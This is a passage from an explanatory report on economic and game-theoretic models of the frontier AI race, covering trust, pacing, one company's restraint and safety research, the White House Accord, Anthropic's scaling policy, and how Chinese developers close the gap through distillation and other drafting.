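- Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may stop at once or may race forever. Each is willing to stop at the same time as the other, but not to stop first.
- Above about 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the other firm seems likely to hold out. An endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows. If each gives the other an even chance of being rational, its probability is at most about 4%.

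These thresholds are low because the hazard is so high that even a small chance of ending the race is worth a gamble. If the hazard were 0.51 instead of 1, with everything else the same, the same formulas would make every equilibrium an endless race unless each firm thought the other was at least about 50% likely to be rational. Firms need the most trust when a race is only slightly more dangerous than it is profitable.

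Even high trust protects the world only if it is justified, because if one firm is the type that never stops, frontier AI keeps advancing whatever the other does.

The model may also apply to governments, so it matters whether a government is right to think that its rival will never slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But it finds a widespread story in the United States that the race is already under way, and quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the paper is right about China, American leaders could produce the race they fear, because a government that announces it must win gives its rivals a reason to think it will never slow down.

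Trust is harder with more developers. When every firm sees every stop immediately, the argument for the ceiling holds for any number of firms, because each can count on the rest to stop in response. But if each of a laboratory's four rivals is independently 90% likely to stop if the others do, the chance that all four will stop is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Fudenberg and Koh do not extend their analysis of trust beyond two firms. They point to a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which adds market structure to the kind of one-time choice that Armstrong and colleagues study. In that simpler model, splitting the field among more teams usually raises the risk by making teams more reckless, even when trust plays no part.

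### When slowing down together can last

Stopping for good is a much stronger step than the slower pace Hassabis proposed. A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. Meanwhile, safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely. Frontier capabilities are harmless below that level, but above it both firms face a hazard that may grow with the gap. Pacing in this model means letting capabilities advance exactly as fast as safety.

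Suppose safety advances at half of full speed. A unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and a unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. Racing adds half a unit of progress per period compared with pacing. If both firms race, the extra profit is therefore worth 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 to each. But if the rival is going to race anyway, a firm that also races gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 over one that slows down. The possible equilibria depend on how the hazard of racing compares with these two numbers:

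| Effective hazard of racing | Equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | The extra profit outweighs the danger even when both race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both do at least as well by pacing, but each races if it expects the other to |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing | The danger is so great that slowing down can pay even against a firm that always races |

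The "effective" hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The strategies in the table depend only on the firms' current positions, and the first row's result concerns pacing forever when the firms start level.

In the middle row, where the effective hazard is 0.9, the firms are in the position that Hassabis and Amodei describe. Two level firms each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, in units of one period's current profit. If a firm that is slightly ahead slowed down until its rival caught up and then raced again, it would get 0.340 against a rival that never slows, compared with 0.345 from racing throughout. That small difference is enough to keep the firm racing.

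Transformer calls the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That fits the two-team example above, where a team gains by cutting corners even when its rival is fully careful, but it doesn't fit the middle row, where a firm does best by pacing if it expects its rival to pace and to respond to any cheating it sees. To get a slowdown in a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to punish cheating or change the payoffs. In the middle row, the firms need a credible reason to expect each other to slow down and a quick way to notice if one doesn't.

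Whether firms can keep to a safe pace also depends on when they start. If the frontier is already far beyond what people can handle safely, waiting for safety research to catch up would cost too much profit and involve too much danger. Under the strategy that otherwise sustains pacing, both firms then race. There may be no equilibrium in which they return to a safe pace, even if they would have kept to one from the beginning.

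Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that pace give up less progress. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed and the hazard were a constant 0.9, the upper limit in the table would fall from 1 to 0.5. Constant racing would then no longer be an equilibrium.

Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. AI companies train and use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn about a model until some time after it exists. A firm that secretly races during this lag builds a lead before the other can respond. If full speed adds one unit of capability per period and the safer pace adds half a unit, a one-period lag gives the racing firm a lead of half a unit.

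With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, a developer that cheats gets 0.345 if its rival notices immediately, which is less than the 0.40 from pacing. The cheat's payoff reaches 0.40 if the rival takes about 0.6 periods to notice, and approaches 0.417 as that lag grows. Pacing can therefore last only if the lag is shorter than about 0.6 periods. When the effective hazard is above 1, pacing can last however long the lag is, because the danger outweighs the benefit of a secret lead.

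Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, could shorten the lag by working inside the companies.

### Which information helps?

Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises risk, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly found that it helps. Both can be right, because their models deal with different information at different times.

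In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong everyone is before they make a single choice. A weak team learns that it needs to take risks, and a leader learns that a rival is close behind. No team can use this information to reward a careful rival, because no team moves again. In the later models, firms see what their rivals do while they can still respond. This gives a firm more reason to slow down if its rival will notice and slow down too, and less reason to cheat if its rival will notice the cheating.

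Information about a rival's conduct doesn't always help either. In *Racing to Ruin*, when news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops. If each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium once news takes less than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.56 periods. Between those speeds, faster news leaves the firms worse off than slower news would.

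Real companies may find it hard to show that they have kept to an agreed pace without also showing how far ahead or behind they are, because rivals could learn both from a report on a company's best internal model. An evaluator could publish only whether each company had stayed within a limit. That would give rivals most of the information they need to cooperate, and less of the information that might tempt them to gamble. Without such a limit, the evaluator could intensify the race by showing a company that it was losing.

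### How people behave in a simulated race

In another group of models, the evolutionary models that Han and colleagues have developed since 2020, firms don't need to reason about each other. Players adopt strategies that have done well, so careless development can spread because it succeeds, even if nobody planned a race. Much of this work examines how incentives and regulation change the share of players who behave unsafely. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) write in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that these models often left out strategies that respond to an opponent's last move.

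Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people choose in two-player races with 338 participants. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time would have had a 30% risk.

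The data supported neither of the two main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Those who were more willing to take risks in a separate test were not significantly more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices made after the first round. The clearest pattern was imitation. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. The effect of position was weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). In a version that left out players' first choices, the reduction was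 about 21% and not statistically significant.

The effect of being ahead or behind also depended on the player's previous choice. The same estimates imply that when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, being ahead slightly raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe again. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore stronger than the data support. The result about imitation is better evidence, and it is more relevant to companies that say they will slow down if others do.

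To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players strongly favour strategies with high payoffs, the model predicts that always playing Unsafe will dominate at the lowest risk, copying after an Unsafe start will do best at intermediate risk, and copying after a Safe start will dominate at the highest risk. But the model fits the participants' choices best when success has very little influence on which strategies spread and players often switch at random. It therefore matches the broad pattern of the data but doesn't show that competition selected these strategies.

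Every participant faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show how much more carefully they would have behaved without a rival. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, whereas a company has a board, staff who can object and months to decide. Still, their indifference between a 60% and a 90% maximum risk is a reason for caution about models in which firms stop as soon as the risk reaches a precise level.

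### What developers have to believe

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The formal models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that a disaster leaves every competitor with nothing, so even a selfish firm has a reason to care about its rival's safety. That assumption fits human extinction, but not a disaster that kills many people and leaves AI companies in business. If companies expected to survive such a disaster, they would accept more risk than the models predict.

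The assumption can also be wrong in the other direction. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models count only their own lost profits. An executive who also cared about everyone else would prefer pacing at a lower level of danger. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and such teams would take even greater risks.

The models also assume that developers agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real developers disagree. Suppose that, in the example where pacing requires an effective hazard of racing of at least 0.5, one firm thinks the hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.4. The second firm sees no reason to slow down, even if it trusts the first completely, so to the first it looks the same as a rival that will never stop. Against such a rival, the first firm also does best by racing. Both therefore race, though neither is irrational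 and the first would have preferred a slower pace. A promise to reciprocate would not help them, but evidence that persuaded the second firm that the hazard was above 0.5 could, because pacing would then be an equilibrium for both.

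## What do restraint by one company and more safety research achieve in a race?

A company that can't persuade its rivals to slow down can still slow down alone or do more safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Gan, quantifies the effects of both in a model where three companies compete for a commercial prize and a catastrophe caused by any one of them would ruin them all. The scenario is illustrative, so the numbers are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating risk.

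### Three companies and one prize

The race covers the same period as Gan's study of pauses, from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each company uses 5% of its compute for safety research. It divides the rest between capability research and customers, in proportions it chooses at the start and doesn't change.

Each company's compute doubles every six months, regardless of what the company does. Quadrupling the compute used for capability research doubles the speed of progress. Better AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten from start to finish. If a company cuts the share of its compute that it uses for capability research from 50% to 25%, it finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the company has more compute by the time it reaches each capability level.

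At full speed, half the hazard is state risk and half is step risk. Safety knowledge lowers both. When the companies go at the same speed, each causes a third of the total hazard.

If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a business worth, say, 100, and one of them also wins a prize of 300 for leading the market. A head start helps but doesn't decide the winner, since customers may switch to a later model. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two level rivals would win 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

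### When a company accepts another month of delay

Suppose the three companies are level. If there is no catastrophe, each can expect 100 plus a third of 300, or 200. If one finishes a month later than the others, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers its expected payoff by 5, or 2.5%. It loses another 0.25% because the money comes a month later, for a total loss of 2.75%.

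In return, the company's systems become safer. Gan uses V for the "value of a month", the cumulative hazard that disappears if every company takes one month longer. (This is not the V in the formula for U, which stands for the benefits of AI.) If only one of three companies takes the extra month, the hazard falls by V/3. A small cut in cumulative hazard raises the chance of survival by about the same percentage, so the company accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%. V must therefore be at least 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

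With N companies, the break-even point is

V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N

and multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

Here the monthly cost of waiting, r, is 0.25%. The contest's sensitivity, κ (kappa), is 7.5% per month of lead. The prize's share of the industry's total value, π, is 300 ÷ 600, or 0.5. The cost of waiting therefore accounts for 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25%, and the prize accounts for the other 7.5.

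Under a common rule, a limit on speed that binds every company, all three take the extra month together. Nobody's chance of winning changes, and the hazard falls by the whole of V. The month is worth taking whenever

V ≥ r

or 0.25%, a thirty-third of what a racing company demands.

V also depends on how fast the companies are going. In Gan's scenario, it is 8.3% when they put half their compute into capability research. It falls as they slow down, because the extra time has already removed much of the hazard while each further month still adds exposure to the AI in use. Racing companies stop slowing down when V reaches 8.3%, whereas a common rule would keep slowing them until V reached 0.25%.

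### How much faster the race goes

The gap between those two stopping points has a large effect on speed and risk:

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
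| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The ideal common rule nearly stops capability research, which is possible only if nobody outside the rule can catch up. The 12-month limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With that limit, a common rule lowers risk by 28 percentage points instead of 69.

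The companies race because they want the prize and each counts only a third of the hazard it causes. If speed no longer affected the prize, the probability would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each company counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the probability would fall to 33%. Also ending the competition would then close only the remaining 39% of the gap.

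These shares differ so much because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes needs a cut in hazard three times as large to make up for any private loss, including a worse chance at the prize. Competition for the prize therefore explains over nine-tenths of the gap only if that competition is removed first. Gan's average for its share over both orders of removal is 65%.

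More companies make the race faster because each has more rivals to take the prize from and factors a smaller share of the hazard into its decisions. But in the model, every newcomer has its own compute, which makes the effect stronger than if newcomers had to compete with the others for chips.

### What happens when one company slows down

Gan holds one company at a lower research share and lets the other two respond:

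| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one company adopts the pace of the ideal common rule on its own. Its rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk falls by 18 points. This is a large benefit, but Gan's formulas imply that the rivals finish only slightly later, after about 20 months instead of 18.

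Most of the benefit comes from the restrained company's own systems. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. The rivals slow down because the restrained company now has almost no chance of winning. Each rival therefore wins about half the time and gains slightly less from extra speed. The V at which they accept another month of delay falls from 8.3% to about 7.5%.

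When one company slows down, it loses out and most of the benefit goes to others. Its expected payoff, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe and the losses from waiting, falls from about 48 to 38, although its chance of surviving rises from 25% to 43%. Each rival's payoff roughly doubles, to about 100. If a common rule slowed all three companies, they would each get about 160, but each could then do even better by speeding up again. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not last.

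That conclusion depends on the companies choosing their speed only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, companies can see when a rival speeds up and respond, so they can sustain a shared slow pace. Gan's result is therefore a good guide only to pledges that rivals cannot monitor.

Whether rivals slow down or speed up in response to a small act of restraint depends on the assumed size of the prize relative to the business each company keeps anyway. With N companies, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N−2) times that business, and speed up if it is less. With three companies the threshold is 3. Gan's prize of 300 against a business of 100 is exactly at the threshold, so a small slowdown by one company causes no response. With five companies, the prize would have to be more than 15 times that business before the others slowed down.

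The model also leaves out the possibility that others do the work a company gives up when it slows down, because the company keeps its researchers and uses its spare compute to serve its own customers.

Suppose the 20% chance of catastrophe assumed in the running example comes equally from three companies. If one removes its share of the hazard and the others carry on as before, the probability falls to 13.8%. If the others take over enough of its work to add back half of that share, the probability falls only to 17%.

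### Why some of the gain from safety research disappears

Safety research makes the remaining hazard smaller, so another month of delay removes less of it. A racing company then has less reason to be patient. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share and letting the companies choose their speed again:

| Compute for safety research | Capability research in a race | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
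|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the share of compute for safety research from 5% to 25% makes researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The formulas would give a risk of about 46% if the companies kept capability research at 50%. But the companies speed up, which raises the risk to 53.6% and removes about a quarter of the benefit.

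More productive safety research also speeds up the race. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge and the companies did not speed up, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising capability research to 61% of their compute, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tries, up to twice the original productivity, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

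Most of the gain therefore remains. In the running example, if safety research would lower the assumed 20% risk to 15% with no change in speed, an offset of this size would leave it at about 16.3% to 16.7%. This calculation borrows percentages from a much more dangerous scenario, so it only illustrates the mechanism.

Despite the offset, extra safety research reduces risk far more in the race than under a common rule. Raising the share of safety research from 5% to 25% removes 21 points of risk when companies race, but less than 2 points when they go slowly, because going slowly already removes most of the risk. This is a reason to do more safety research if companies are going to race anyway.

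The size of the offset is uncertain because companies in the model earn nothing from customers during the race. When they use 25% of their compute for safety research and 75% for capability research, they have none left for customers, which no real company could afford for long. A need for revenue would limit how much companies could speed up. The lack of revenue in the model is also why Gan sets the safety share instead of letting companies choose it. Otherwise, they would move all their customers' compute into safety research, since serving customers earns them nothing.

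These results are for extra safety research by all three companies. Extra research by one company would have less effect in the model, because its findings protect only its own systems. In reality, it could have more effect than in the model if rivals used what it published.

### Why publishing everything would slow the race

If every company published its capability findings at once, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Speed would then no longer help anyone win the prize.

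Publication would also make each company count all the hazard its research adds. A company supplies a third of the shared research, so a small increase in its effort has a third of the effect on everyone's finishing date and a third of the effect on the total hazard. The thirds cancel when the company compares the two, so even without a common rule, it stops where that rule would, at V = r. Ending the competition for the prize without sharing research would leave V at Nr, or 0.75%.

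This result holds only if companies publish all their research immediately. A company that withholds some research or publishes it late regains a head start. The most capable models are mostly closed, and in May 2026 *Our latest work*, a list of publications by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that open models were four months behind them. In Gan's model, a four-month lead would multiply a company's odds of beating a rival by about 1.35, so competition for the prize would still reward speed.

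Gan doesn't account for published findings also reaching companies in other countries. A domestic rule that required publication could slow American companies while helping foreign ones catch up. The only danger in Gan's model is an AI that escapes human control, so it leaves out the harm people could do with a powerful published system. The result explains how secrecy contributes to the race, but it is weak support for releasing powerful AI systems today.

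### How well the numbers hold up

The AI Futures Project offered the scenario's 18 months and 75% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. The model can therefore show how much slower the same companies would go under other arrangements, but not how fast real companies race or how dangerous a race is.

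Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%. A common rule lowers that risk to 3.8%. Racing companies still require a month of delay to remove much more hazard than companies under the common rule do, 1.7% compared with 0.25%, but the ratio falls from 33 to about 7. With the running example's assumed 20% risk, the 1.7% scales to about 1.3%.

The prize matters less in this safer scenario. Ending the competition for it closes 69% of the gap if that change is made first and 20% if it is made second, an average of 44%. Commercial competition is therefore the main cause of the race only when the danger is high.

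Restraint by one company may look better when the risk is lower, though Gan doesn't report that case. When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, removing the hazard from one company does limited good because the other two would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. If rivals didn't respond at all, one company's restraint would achieve about 20% of the common rule's gain in the 75% scenario and about 31% in the 25% scenario, according to the formulas. The 27% figure therefore isn't constant, but one company achieves well under half of the common rule's gain in both scenarios.

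Some plausible assumptions make the fit to a 50% research share impossible:

- If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, companies would go faster than assumed even without a prize. Surveyed AI researchers' median estimates of 5–10% are below this limit, though they don't assume a full-speed race.
- If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no κ makes 50% the best choice. Each month of exposure is then so dangerous that a company does better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing flat out. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period run from 9 to 18 months.
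- If state risk makes up more than about 79% of the hazard, or a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%, the fit fails as well.

The race can continue even when the fit fails. When Gan keeps κ at its original value and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, the companies put 95% of their compute into capability research, and the risk is 77% or 79%. A rule common to all the companies still lowers the risk to below 10%.

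The case for restraint is weakened more if safety research achieves little. If the research is three-quarters as productive as assumed, companies race as fast as they can and the risk rises to 89%. If there is no learning, V is negative at every speed, because delay only adds exposure. Companies would then not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule.

A common rule still does better than a race under large changes in risk and timing, provided that people learn something useful in the extra time. Restraint by one company is weak because it leaves the other companies' systems in place. Safety research plausibly loses some of its effect to faster racing whenever companies weigh danger against speed, but the 26–34% figure comes from one set of assumptions. Gan also counts no hazard after the period ends. If powerful AI remained dangerous then, the difference between a race and a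 common rule could be larger or smaller.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* commits each company to four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

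The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast a company develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also names no common auditor or testing method.

In Gan's model, such an agreement doesn't reduce the incentive to race, but it can lower risk by making companies do more or better safety research. Even if it led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, which it doesn't require, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit of 5% on capability research would lower the risk to 40% with no extra safety research.

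The AI Futures Project has proposed both measures together. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. The minimum for customers is what would slow the race, and the Accord has no equivalent.

The signatories say it may make sense to turn their commitments into law over time. That could make companies carry out their audits more faithfully, but each could still choose its own speed. A rule on speed written by the companies themselves would raise a legal problem, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan thinks an agreement on research pace differs from one on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting it would be harmless.

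If outside auditors told companies how fast their rivals were advancing, a shared slow pace would be easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh found. Gan's model leaves out this role for auditors. Under the Accord, their only task is to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

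## If the leading developers slow down, do the others overtake them?

Seven months before the White House Accord, Anthropic explained why it would not promise to slow down alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic said this situation had not arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

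The argument that less careful developers will overtake a leader that slows down depends above all on rivals keeping their speed, and some of them are fast partly because of the leader. When a leader pauses, the next-fastest developer sets the pace, and that developer isn't necessarily the least careful one. A leader can also make the world safer even if it falls behind. In Gan's model, one company that slows down alone achieves about 27% of what a common rule would.

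### What Anthropic stopped promising

From 2023, Anthropic's policy listed dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, for example, is now only a recommendation.

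The old promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace to a footnote in the first version. The footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new policy therefore changes the starting point more than the logic. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones that it promises to strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

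Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the argument and lists the cases in which the company would delay. These cases involve "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. This commitment applies only while Anthropic thinks its lead is significant. If every competitor near that level can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

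Neither promise covers the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The second promise resembles the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm stays slow as long as it sees the other do so. It also shares that strategy's weakness when there are many firms, because a single competitor that can't show it is careful releases Anthropic from the promise.

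In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he appreciates that it admitted this before breaking any of them. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

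They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have moved governments to act. A report concluding that the risk is too high would not have the same effect if the company carried on anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first one, so competitors do sometimes follow a leader's example. But writing a policy is much easier than stopping a training run, and it is untested whether competitors would also follow a pause.

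### How advances reach followers

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk used the word *drafting* for everything that Chinese AI companies gain from American work. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with much less effort.

Followers get some of the leading developers' knowledge for free, because researchers publish papers and blog posts, employees take what they know to new jobs, and people talk at parties in San Francisco. A follower that learns which methods worked can skip the experiments that failed. Followers also pay less for training data and for the simulated tasks that models practise on. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest versions, and the sellers often offer the same products to everyone months later at a fraction of the price.

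Followers can also learn from the leader's finished models through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk cites a February disclosure that Chinese companies had 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models for this purpose, and a later campaign in which Alibaba had 151 million. Chinese companies also use American chips, which they smuggle in or rent from data centres abroad. Spies can steal methods or whole models.

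Anthropic says Chinese developers are close to the frontier because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. This is hard to reconcile with its argument against pausing, because if Chinese developers are close only because they learn from American models, they would have less to learn from if American companies stopped. The two positions are more consistent if the developers that would take the lead if Anthropic paused are other American companies, which don't need to distill Anthropic's models to build good ones.

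Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique and objects to American companies calling it theft.

The leading companies have begun to hide their models' full reasoning from customers and to screen for suspicious use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data harvested by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around it. Resellers in China already offer access through foreign accounts. Customers who use a model for programming still have to see the code it writes and the tools it runs, so a follower can train on those without seeing the reasoning.

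Followers that catch up with a capability often pass it on. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run and adapt the models. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, about 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are based on Chinese originals. A company far from the frontier can therefore build on the work of Chinese developers, who are themselves building on the work of American ones.

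### How far behind are they?

According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Chan estimated it at "several months or more" in written testimony to a congressional committee.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller gap on cybersecurity tasks. Leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. This is good evidence that the gap has narrowed in one dangerous field, but a model can be closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than on other tasks.

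All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. That time can only be forecast, and it can be longer than the lag.

Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington, was public by April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu expected China to match it before the end of the year, while an American think tank predicted it would do so in February 2027. The later date would mean a lag of about ten months.

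Release dates also distort the comparison because released models improve in jumps. Suppose a follower improves as fast as the leader but releases a model only every four months. It will look about four months further behind on the day before a release than on the day after.

Unreleased models cause a bigger distortion. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so comparing released models understates the American lead. ChinaTalk adds two months to correct for this, which would make the lead about nine months, but the adjustment is one author's judgment.

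### What drafting is worth

To estimate how far behind China would be without drafting, ChinaTalk uses work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Past progress suggests that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months.

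The Institute for Progress then estimates, partly from experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that distillation cuts the 13-month lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a lead close to the seven months that Epoch measures. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't precisely confirm the estimate, because evidence on distillation is scarce and the hidden models would make the true lead longer. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole saves followers more than 6.5 months, because they also gain from cheaper data, stolen secrets and published methods.

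A small calculation, which is not ChinaTalk's own, shows what follows for a slowdown. Suppose that a follower without drafting would be 13 months behind the leader's planned schedule, and that drafting always brings it halfway from there to wherever the leader is. It is now 6.5 months behind. If the leader falls D months behind its own plan, the follower has less to copy and loses D/2 months. The lead shrinks to

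(13 − D) / 2

instead of 6.5 − D, as it would if the follower kept its speed:

| Leader's delay against its plan | Lead if the follower keeps its speed | Lead if drafting closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | 2.5 months behind | 2 months |
| 12 months | 5.5 months behind | 0.5 months |

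The leader can then delay for 13 months, twice its present lead, before the follower catches up. This limit equals the lag the follower would have on its own. If following the leader saved the follower only two months and the present lag were seven, the limit would be nine months.

For a short slowdown, the middle column may be more accurate. A follower half a year behind could still learn from the leader's last half year of published work and released models, so it would not slow down immediately.

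Blocking distillation would give only limited help to a leader that wants to slow down. If nothing spread at all, the lead would start at 13 months instead of 6.5, but each month of delay would shorten it by a full month. The lead would be larger until the thirteenth month, when it would run out in either case.

By the same rule, if American companies gave up half of their computing power, they would lose one doubling, or about 3.25 months, and their lead would fall to about 4.9 months. If they gave up three-quarters, it would fall to about 3.25 months. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A slowdown of about a year, as in the compute-reallocation proposal, would use up nearly all of the lead.

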